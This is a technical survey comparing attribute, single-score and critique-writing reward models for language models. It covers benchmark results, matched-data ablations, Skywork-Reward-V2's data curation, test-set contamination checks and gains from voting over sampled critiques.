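Attribute models have become rare in new comparisons. Two suites from 2026 include both scalar models and judges that write text, but neither suite's main results include the attribute models Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and SteerLM-RM-70B. The main results also omit DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and branch-and-rethink. Most of the generative judges are general-purpose models prompted to judge, so the results provide little evidence about critique models trained for the task.

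Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested more than 20 reward models on answers that were at least 200 tokens long and averaged around 3,000. The model must pick the best of four answers in four of the benchmark's five parts, and the better of two in the Reasoning part. The table also includes the paper's RewardBench 2 scores for comparison.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench 2 | Long-form RewardBench | Its Reasoning part |
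|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 77.2 | 73.6 | 90.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 72.3 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| INF-ORM | Single-score | 76.5 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Attribute | 73.9 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

On RewardBench 2, the best prompted judge leads INF-ORM by only 0.7 points, and URM beats GPT-4.1. On long answers, URM falls well behind GPT-4.1. A single-score model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, with just 3 billion parameters, has the top long-answer score at 74.9, but its lead over GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much.

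Huang and colleagues conclude that generative models are better at reasoning because they write out their reasoning. The advantage is not uniform, since only Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeds 90% and the small Skywork model, at 78.7%, slightly outscores GPT-4.1. In the other four parts, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels, so a high score there means agreement with those models. Even so, GPT-4o as a judge scores only 60.9 overall, which suggests that it judges quite differently without a list of weighted criteria to follow.

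The few models trained specifically as judges did badly, mostly because they often failed to give a valid choice. Their developers had trained them to compare two answers, and the skill did not carry over to choosing among four. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B picked the best of four answers 51.6% of the time, but 23.3% of its outputs contained no valid choice, and its accuracy on the rest was about 67%. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B gave no valid choice in 68.8% of cases.

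*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests ArmoRM on research reports, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The reports are grouped into 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets, with similar lengths within each group so that a preference for longer text would not help much. ArmoRM averages 55.3, against 63.8 for the best single-score model and 78.9 for the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On pairs alone, ArmoRM gets 58.8%, with a margin of error of 7.6 points, so it is only just distinguishable from guessing. Prometheus-7b-v2.0, which was trained to write critiques, gets 50.3%.

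The prompted judges saw all the reports in a group side by side, while ArmoRM scored each one separately. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues made the judges score reports one at a time, accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points. Qwen3-235B-Instruct dropped from 81.3% to 52.5%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 80.0% to 50.6%, both below ArmoRM. The judges gave many reports an 80 or an 85, which produced ties that the suite does not count as correct. Much of the judges' advantage on these reports therefore depends on comparing them directly.

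## Comparisons that hold the base model and data fixed

Branch-and-rethink's large lead over ArmoRM on RM-Bench could come from its newer base model, its training data or its critiques. Isolating the effect of critiques requires training the same base model on the same pairs with and without critiques. Several teams have come close to this, but each comparison also differed in some other way, most often because a stronger model supplied critiques for training.

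### Attributes and justifications on matched data

Matched data are rare, because attribute models need ratings and Bradley-Terry models need preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released both for the same prompts and answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two answers on the five HelpSteer attributes, then chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. The preferences contain information that the ratings lack, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

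The team trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
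| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |
| Judge that writes a justification, then a verdict | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| Judge that writes only a verdict | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

The scaled version multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by the strength of the preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

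A pair in which one answer is much better counts three times as much as a pair in which it is slightly better. This weighting raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7, close to the 93.0 for helpfulness regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. Combining ratings and preferences did slightly better than either alone.

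Predicting four attributes in addition to helpfulness did not improve overall accuracy. The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower overall than the helpfulness-only model and 1.3 points higher on Chat Hard, a difference of about six of the 456 pairs. Chance could explain either gap. The result is unsurprising because helpfulness and correctness ratings are nearly interchangeable in these data. A five-attribute score also depends on how well its weights are chosen.

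The judge that wrote a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 of the judge that gave only a verdict. Justifications raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Chat Hard but lowered it by 6.0 points on Reasoning. The justification judge trails the scaled Bradley-Terry model by 4.6 points, and 1.9 of these come from the justification. The other 2.7 points are the gap between the scaled Bradley-Terry model and the verdict-only judge, which has to compare two answers in text and does not learn from preference strength.

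This is weak evidence against critiques in general. The judge learned to imitate short explanations that annotators wrote after making their choices, and these need not contain the steps that would lead someone to the right choice. Wang and colleagues also caution that the training set has only about 6,600 tasks, all from general conversation, and that more structured justifications might give a different result. Training on up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, mostly through gains on Chat Hard.

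### Critiques from a stronger model

By contrast, CLoud scored higher on RewardBench than classic single-score models, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. Ankner and colleagues trained both kinds from the same Llama-3 base models on the same preference pairs. They tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for both kinds and trained each model with two random seeds. CLoud led in all four sections, and the 8B CLoud model beat the 70B classic model on Chat and Safety.

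Both kinds of model learned from preference labels by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, but only CLoud also learned from that model's critiques. Some of CLoud's gain may therefore come from what it learned from a much larger model. Training a model on the critiques and then having it score answers without writing any would test this. If that model gained as much as CLoud, writing a critique at test time would be unnecessary.

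Writing critiques also did not always improve accuracy. When Ankner and colleagues trained the reward head on the 405B model's critiques instead of CLoud's own, accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. The loss at 8B exceeds CLoud's 4.65-point gain over the classic model, so an 8B model that writes critiques but whose reward head was not trained on them would score about a point below the classic model.

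The gains also start from a low baseline. CLoud's RewardBench averages were roughly 76 at 8B and 83 at 70B, while FsfairX, the 8B single-score model that ArmoRM builds on, reached 84.7 after training on different preference data. Critiques may add less to a scalar model already trained on better preference pairs.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) used other language models to write all the critiques, which the reward models then read together with the answers. Across several base models, high-quality critiques improved accuracy and let the reward models learn from fewer preference pairs. Critiques evidently contain information that a reward model can use, but in this design some of it comes from a second model's judgment of the answer.

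Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the stronger teacher. Their model, Critic-RM, learns from critiques that its own base model wrote:

1. The base model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The developers keep a preference pair only if the chosen answer has the higher average score.
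3. The base model improves the remaining critiques, either by summarising them or by ranking them and keeping the best.
4. Training starts with critique-writing alone and shifts towards scoring in the last epoch, because reward models tend to overfit when they train on the same pairs repeatedly.

Like CLoud, the finished model writes a critique and then calculates a score with an extra output layer. Yu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3%, which is better evidence than CLoud's that critiques can help without knowledge from a larger model. However, the range includes comparisons with prompted judges as well as standard reward models, so not all of it measures the effect of adding critiques to a reward model. Some of the gain may also come from the filter in the second step, which removes pairs on which the base model disagrees with the human label. Some of those labels are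 probably wrong, so a standard reward model might also improve if it trained only on the remaining pairs.

### A lead that depends on the test and the decoding

At DeepSeek, Liu and colleagues retrained several kinds of reward model from Gemma-2-27B, using all the training data that each design could accept.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
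| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Scalar model that compares pairs | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

CLoud's advantage over a classic model shrinks to 0.1 points on average here. DeepSeek-GRM leads the Bradley-Terry model by 1.3 points on average, but this depends heavily on its 11.1-point lead on RMB, whose labels come from a language model. Over the other three columns, the Bradley-Terry model averages 72.2 and DeepSeek-GRM 70.2. The Bradley-Terry model is better at predicting Chatbot Arena users' votes, and 6.9 points better at identifying correct answers when a program has checked correctness.

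DeepSeek-GRM's lead also depends on how it generates its text. It averages 69.9 with greedy decoding (temperature zero) but 67.9 with one critique sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The lower score is below CLoud's 68.5 at the same setting and the Bradley-Terry model's 68.6, which does not depend on decoding. The 2.0-point drop is larger than DeepSeek-GRM's lead over any model in the table. Voting over 32 critiques raises its average to 71.0.

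The training data also differ somewhat. DeepSeek-GRM's first stage includes general instruction examples, which have no preference labels for a Bradley-Terry model to learn from. Removing these examples lowers DeepSeek-GRM's average after that stage from 68.8 to 63.3. They probably preserve the model's ability to write usable text and teach it little about preferences, but DeepSeek-GRM needs them to score as well as a scalar model trained without them.

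Performance also depends on what the model writes. When Liu and colleagues removed the step in which DeepSeek-GRM generates its own criteria, its average score with greedy decoding fell from 69.9 to 67.5. Both versions write critiques, so the result supports writing criteria with a critique over writing a critique alone.

### Gains in maths and code

The Bradley-Terry model's lead on PPE Correctness seems to contradict the RM-Bench results, where reasoning models gain most in maths and code. Both suites even take maths problems from MATH.

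A likely explanation is that RM-R1 solves the problem before it judges, while DeepSeek-GRM grades answers against general criteria. DeepSeek-GRM's base model, Gemma-2-27B, also predates reasoning models trained on long worked solutions. Its maths score on RM-Bench was unremarkable.

However, long reasoning is not enough without training as a judge. Liu and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a judge on 300 RewardBench examples, and it scored lower than a 236B model that had completed only the first stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training.

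*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence about maths. It compares Bradley-Terry and critique models trained on the same preference data but from different base models. The Bradley-Terry models start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The critique models start from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a related reasoning model, and are trained with reinforcement learning, much like DeepSeek-GRM. The table shows their RM-Bench scores without voting. "English" means the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference.

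| Preference data | Kind | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | Bradley-Terry | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 |
| | Critique | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 |
| English | Bradley-Terry | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 79.9 |
| | Critique | 73.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual | Bradley-Terry | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 82.4 |
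| | Critique | 77.2 | 91.9 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 84.2 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Bradley-Terry | 77.6 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 93.8 | 77.3 |
| | Critique | 69.9 | 91.2 | 73.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 |

With all four data sets, the critique model leads in maths and code but gains almost nothing in chat or safety. With two of them, it loses 8 or 9 points in chat. The size of those losses is uncertain because RM-Bench has few chat prompts, but there is no sign of a general improvement in judging conversation.

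Most of the critique models' skill at maths probably comes from the reasoning model they started from, and they use the critique to apply it. They score between 91.2 and 92.7 in maths with all four data sets, even though HelpSteer2-Preference is much smaller than the full HelpSteer3-Preference. The Bradley-Terry models' maths scores range from 74.1 to 84.5, depending on the preference data. Wang and colleagues first tried to train a critique model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base of the Bradley-Terry models, but failed. They concluded that their method needs a model that already reasons before it responds.

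The critique model's lead over the Bradley-Terry model is less consistent on JudgeBench. The critique model scores 75.1 and the Bradley-Terry model 68.9 when trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference. When trained on only the English part, the critique model scores 73.4 and the Bradley-Terry model 73.7.

Wang and colleagues left out RewardBench because the chosen answers in its maths pairs appear in a box, while the rejected ones follow "# Answer". A model could pick the right solution from this formatting. This weakens the RewardBench evidence against written justifications, because they lowered accuracy mainly in the Reasoning category.

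Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, kept the base model fixed. All three models in the next table start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score | 70.2 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| Generative baseline | 74.8 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| GRAM-R² | 76.0 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 81.0 |

The generative baseline appears to learn only to output the label of the better answer. If so, 3.2 points of the 9.7-point gain on RM-Bench come from comparing both answers and giving a verdict in text, without a critique. Moving from this baseline to GRAM-R² adds 8.7 points in maths but only 1.2 in chat, a pattern similar to the HelpSteer3-Preference results. With a 3B base model, the same change adds 16.7 points in maths and 2.1 in chat.

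That step changes several things at once. A separate 14B model built on Qwen3 was first trained on human feedback to explain why a given label is correct. It then wrote explanations, or rationales, for a million labelled pairs. GRAM-R² trained on these, labelled another 1.5 million examples itself in three rounds, and trained on those with further rationales from the 14B model. The last stage used human feedback from HelpSteer3. The comparison therefore measures the whole method and can't isolate how much of the result depends on writing a rationale before the verdict.

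With voting over 16 outputs, GRAM-R² scores 86.1, which gives its headline gains of 10.1 points over the single-score model and 6.9 over the generative baseline. With a single output, the gains are 9.7 and 6.5 points.

### Reasoning first or answering directly

The RM-R1 ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, more closely isolate the effect of writing out reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained some judges from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to reason before giving a verdict and others to give the verdict directly. In the table, "imitation" means RM-R1's distillation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3.

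| Training data | Training | Reasons before the verdict? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Direct verdicts | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Full | Imitation, then direct verdicts | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Full | RM-R1: imitation, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| About 9,000 pairs | Direct verdicts | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| About 9,000 pairs | Imitation only | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

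On the full data, RM-R1 beats the direct judge by 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The judge in the second row was trained on the stronger models' reasoning, then trained to answer without writing any. A similar check would help with CLoud. This judge scored 1.3 points higher than the direct judge on RM-Bench and 0.5 lower on RMB. Knowledge from stronger models therefore explains only part of RM-R1's gain on RM-Bench and none of its gain on RMB. However, RM-R1 also used reinforcement learning, while the direct judges were trained on examples.

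The two rows for 9,000 pairs avoid that difference because both judges learned by imitating examples. Reasoning adds 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. This is good evidence that reasoning helps a pairwise judge, but most of the benefit appears on RMB, whose labels come from a language model. Reasoning in the style of Claude and o3 may bring a judge closer to another language model's criteria.

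Chen and colleagues also added RM-R1's parts one by one and measured RewardBench accuracy. The untrained judge scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning raised this to 89.5, rubrics to 90.1, sorting tasks into chat and reasoning to 90.8, and imitation of stronger models to 91.4. The last three gains are 0.6 or 0.7 points each, too small to distinguish from chance with these figures alone. The judge with rubrics and sorting but no imitation scored about the same (90.8) as the one that learned to answer directly (90.9).

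In another experiment, they trained versions of one 14B reasoning model on identical data with limits of 512 to 8,192 tokens. Each version had the same limit in training and testing. Average accuracy over the three suites rose with the limit. This supports the view that longer reasoning improves judgments, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from the content of the reasoning and how much from the extra computation.

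These RM-R1 experiments test whether a judge that prints a verdict should reason first. None of them includes a model with a scalar output layer, so they do not show whether the judge would beat a scalar model trained on the same pairs. The comparison of seven models in *EnGRICH* does not show this either, because all seven write a critique before choosing an answer.

### Rubrics that lower accuracy

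Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that giving a judge a list of criteria can worsen its judgments, so relevant text does not always help. In their experiment, one model reads the prompt and writes a rubric, and a judge then uses the rubric to choose the best answer. The judge's parameters stay the same with and without the rubric. Rubric-ARM-8B is a pair of models trained for these two roles.

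| Judge | Who writes the rubric | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No rubric | 57.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50.6 | 78.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | No rubric | 62.0 | 85.5 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | Rubric-ARM-8B | 60.8 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No rubric | 68.3 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.7 | 88.0 |

The effect varies by domain. When Qwen3-8B used rubrics from Rubric-ARM-8B, its accuracy on precise instruction following rose from 30.0% to 39.4%, but its accuracy on safety fell from 69.6% to 41.1%. The fall in safety is large enough to account for the entire drop in its RewardBench 2 average. A rubric for a harmful request might, for example, include complete and practical steps as a criterion, which would favour a harmful answer over a refusal.

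Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures. The rubric lacked an important criterion in 34.2% of cases and was misaligned or too rigid in 24.1%. They attribute this mainly to the rubric being written without access to the answers. A rubric written from the prompt alone can't be tailored to two answers that differ in only one fact. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM process the answers before writing their criteria, so the finding does not apply directly to them.

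In preliminary tests for DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B judge responses using criteria it had written itself. Its score rose from 59.1 to 64.0 on Chat Hard but slipped from 56.1 to 55.8 on IFEval, a part of PPE that tests instruction following. With only the criteria that had led to correct scores, it reached 68.0 on Chat Hard and 57.3 on IFEval. Selecting those criteria required the correct labels, which a judge doesn't have in actual use.

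Yue and colleagues' method, Eval-Skill, replaces the rubric for each prompt with reusable instructions for each domain, including a procedure for comparing answers. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 57.0 to 70.5. The instructions came from 100 labelled cases per domain of the same suite, so part of the gain may come from learning how that suite defines a good answer. Still, only the instructions changed, so two critique models can differ widely in accuracy because of their instructions.

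### Most of the baselines are single-score models

Almost none of these experiments compares critiques with attribute ratings.

| Experiment | Scalar baseline | Main differences besides the critique |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Attribute and single-score | Pairwise format, use of preference strength |
| CLoud | Single-score | Teaching from a 405B model |
| Critic-RM | Single-score | Filtered training pairs |
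| DeepSeek-GRM | Single-score | General instruction data, scores written as text |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Single-score | Base model |
| GRAM-R² | Single-score | Rationales from a 14B model, extra data |
| RM-R1 | None | Reasoning from stronger models, reinforcement learning |
| Rubrics for each prompt | None | None in the judge, only its prompt changes |

In the one experiment with an attribute model, that model scored 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 88.1 for the critique model. This is evidence against judges that imitate short human justifications, but it provides little evidence about reasoning models such as RM-R1, which learn differently and have their largest advantage on other benchmarks.

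With matched data, attribute and single-score models scored about the same on RewardBench, the only benchmark with matched scores. This suggests that a critique model that beats a single-score model there should also beat an attribute model with the same training. On RM-Bench, however, ArmoRM and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B did better than their single-score starting models when the wrong answer looked more elaborate, and worse when the right one did. A critique model's lead could therefore be smaller over an attribute model than over a single-score model on pairs where style misleads, and larger where style helps.

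A direct test would need no new annotations because NVIDIA has released both ratings and preferences for the HelpSteer2 answers. A researcher could start from the same base model, train an attribute model on the ratings and a reasoning model on the preferences, and evaluate both on RM-Bench.

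## Training data, overlap with the tests and repeated sampling

RM-R1 Distilled 32B scores 83.9 on RM-Bench, well above the single-score INF-ORM. In July 2025, Skywork released a single-score model a quarter of RM-R1's size that scores 92.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) trained it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and no critiques, and their main change was to the training data.

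### 26 million curated pairs

The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs, human annotators checked labels. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. The team also trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and searched the pool for pairs similar to those it found difficult. If the reward model gave the better answer a probability p, the number of similar pairs was

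k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Eight similar pairs were added for each pair the model got wrong, and one for each pair it got right with a probability of 0.9. Language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the cycle ran eight times.

The second stage needed no human work. The main filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs and either language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. An experimental version of the finished model was also trained on discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

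| Test suite | ArmoRM, 8B | Skywork's earlier 8B model, v0.2 | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Experimental version, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 71.8 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | 60.6 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
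| RM-Bench | 69.2 | 64.7 | 75.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 62.9 | 70.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 67.4 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

Skywork's earlier model is the most useful baseline because it also builds on Llama 3.1 8B and uses a Bradley-Terry loss, but was trained on only about 80,000 pairs. The new data raised the average by 16.7 points with the same base model and kind of output.

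Skywork-Reward-V2 also scores higher than critique models from the same period. It leads RM-R1 Distilled 32B by 8.9 points on RM-Bench and 16.6 on RMB. J1-Llama-70B, another reasoning judge from 2025, scores 72.9 on PPE Correctness, more than 10 points below Skywork-Reward-V2. A gap between a critique model and an older scalar model may therefore come largely from the scalar model's training data.

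The base model also affects the scores. A Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs, averages 79.3, which is 6.5 points below the Llama version.

### Curation and volume

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve accuracy over the model trained on the starting data, but accuracy kept rising as curated pairs were added. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version's 16 million, were enough for an 8B model to exceed INF-ORM's average.

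In experiments on one round of the first stage, curation by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The annotators' working conditions also made a difference:

| Labels used for training | Average |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Annotators see the conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| They also see notes on the task and the qualities a good answer needs | 72.1 |
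| They also follow the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

The notes in the third row include named qualities, much as an attribute model's ratings do. They helped people choose the better answer, but the finished reward model does not predict them.

Liu and colleagues also used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of about 40 public data sets. The average score was 63.6 with HelpSteer2, 68.2 with HelpSteer3, 69.4 with the best set and 68.9 with all the sets combined. The 4.6-point gap between the two HelpSteer sets is more than three times DeepSeek-GRM's 1.3-point lead over its Bradley-Terry baseline, although the two comparisons use different groups of test suites.

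### No evidence for named attributes

Skywork-Reward-V2 outputs one number, so its success is not evidence for attribute ratings. The same evaluation includes two attribute models, and each scores almost the same as the single-score model it was built from. ArmoRM averages 67.4 and its backbone, FsfairX, averages 67.5. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B averages 69.9 and its starting model averages 70.1.

ArmoRM scores 5.7 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench and 3.6 points higher on RewardBench 2, but it scores lower on the other five suites, with the largest gap, 5.6 points, on RMB.

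### Reasoning models on JudgeBench

Skywork-Reward-V2 did not beat the strongest reasoning models on JudgeBench. The table compares it with DeepSeek-R1 and with OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Experimental version, 8B | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
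| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 86.2 |

The reasoning models lead in reasoning and code, while the scalar models lead in knowledge, so the overall order depends on how the score weights these categories. In the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, the lead author of NVIDIA's HelpSteer papers, points out that JudgeBench officially weights every pair equally, whereas Skywork weighted every category equally. Under the official rule, the experimental version gets 82% and o3-mini (high) 80.9%. The standard 8B model would get about 78.6%, because knowledge makes up 154 of the 350 pairs.

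RewardBench 2 shows a similar split. Malik and colleagues rank Skywork-Reward-V2 first overall, with 84.1 against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.5, but Gemini leads in maths with 89.8 against 77.6. Gemini and o3-mini are general-purpose models. J1-Llama-70B, a model trained as a judge, scores only 60.0 on JudgeBench.

### Test prompts in Skywork's first data set

A reward model may also score well because its training data contain material from the test. The best-documented case is the 80,000 pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected to train Skywork's first reward models, one of which ranked first on RewardBench. RewardBench's lead author, Nathan Lambert, described the overlap in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, a note he posted under the username natolambert.

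Lambert's script searched prompts from both collections for shared runs of at least seven words. It found 673 matches, equal to about 23% of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the script can count a test prompt more than once if it matches more than one source in the Skywork data. Maths accounts for 233 matches and code for 297, so most of the overlap is in the Reasoning section.

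Most of the overlap seems accidental. The main source was Magpie-Ultra, a collection of prompts that Llama 3.1 405B generated from an empty chat template. Lambert thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of the test prompts, which the model then reproduced. A developer could therefore train on test prompts by using machine-written data, without copying the test itself.

Lambert published the matches and a cleaned data set, and marked affected models on the RewardBench ranking. Skywork released its own cleaned version, v0.2, and retrained both models on it. Their RewardBench scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. The overlapping prompts had probably done little to inflate the original scores, perhaps because seeing a prompt doesn't reveal which of the test's answers is better.

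### Doubts about Skywork-Reward-V2

The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt. They later searched prompts and answers for runs as short as five words, used a language model to discard common phrases, and found no further overlap. Such searches can miss a paraphrase or a multiple-choice question with reordered options. Skywork had not released the data when Wang wrote in July 2025, so outsiders could not run their own checks.

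Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench's knowledge questions. These prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, then retested five Skywork models. This change should not affect which answer is correct.

| Model | Original | Without repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 experimental version, Llama 8B | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
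| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First version, v0.1, Llama 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First version, v0.2, Llama 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental version lost 21 of the 154 pairs, about three times as many as the standard model. This suggests it had learned something specific to the format of these prompts, although Wang doesn't consider it proof of contamination. The standard model dropped no more than Skywork's older models, so its 85.8 average deserves less suspicion than the experimental version's 88.6.

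The standard model's 77.3 on PPE Preference is also surprisingly high, given the limit of 60% to 70% that Lambert and colleagues report for older sets of human preferences. PPE Preference comes from Chatbot Arena, and a collection of Chatbot Arena votes gave the best result on this suite, 69.4, of the public data sets that Skywork tested one at a time. These votes may be more predictable than older preference data, or the curated training set may contain closely related conversations, but the published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

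RewardBench 2 offers a somewhat safer comparison because about 70% of its prompts were previously unreleased and it appeared only a month before Skywork-Reward-V2. The standard model leads INF-ORM by 7.6 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 17.4 on RM-Bench and 15.9 on RMB. Inflated scores on the older suites could explain the smaller lead, but so could differences in what the suites test. On a private set of human judgments, Liu and colleagues found 81.2% agreement for their model and 74.3% for GPT-4o. Public test data cannot explain that lead, though training and test labels from the same company may reflect similar standards.

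### Shared ancestry at the top of RewardBench

Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Many of the scalar models at the top are therefore variations on one successful training recipe, so their high ranks are weaker evidence for scalar models than they appear. Some critique models also share part of this recipe. For example, DeepSeek-GRM's training data include Skywork's cleaned 80,000 pairs.

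Small changes to that recipe can improve a RewardBench score without improving the model. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a modified version of Skywork's 27B model, scores 94.4 on RewardBench, just above the original's 94.3, but averages 65.0 over all seven suites, compared with 71.2 for the original.

A shared base model can also give reward models the same preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined 10 leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model preferred "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data. The team found matching differences in the base models' word probabilities.

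These experiments measured scores for single words, not accuracy on pairs, but they give some reason to expect that models built on the same base model will make some of the same mistakes. That would make their benchmark results less independent.

### Accuracy gained by voting

Critique models can also gain accuracy from repeated sampling. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek measured the effect on DeepSeek-GRM by sampling several critiques and adding up their scores.

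| Critiques | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8, filtered | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
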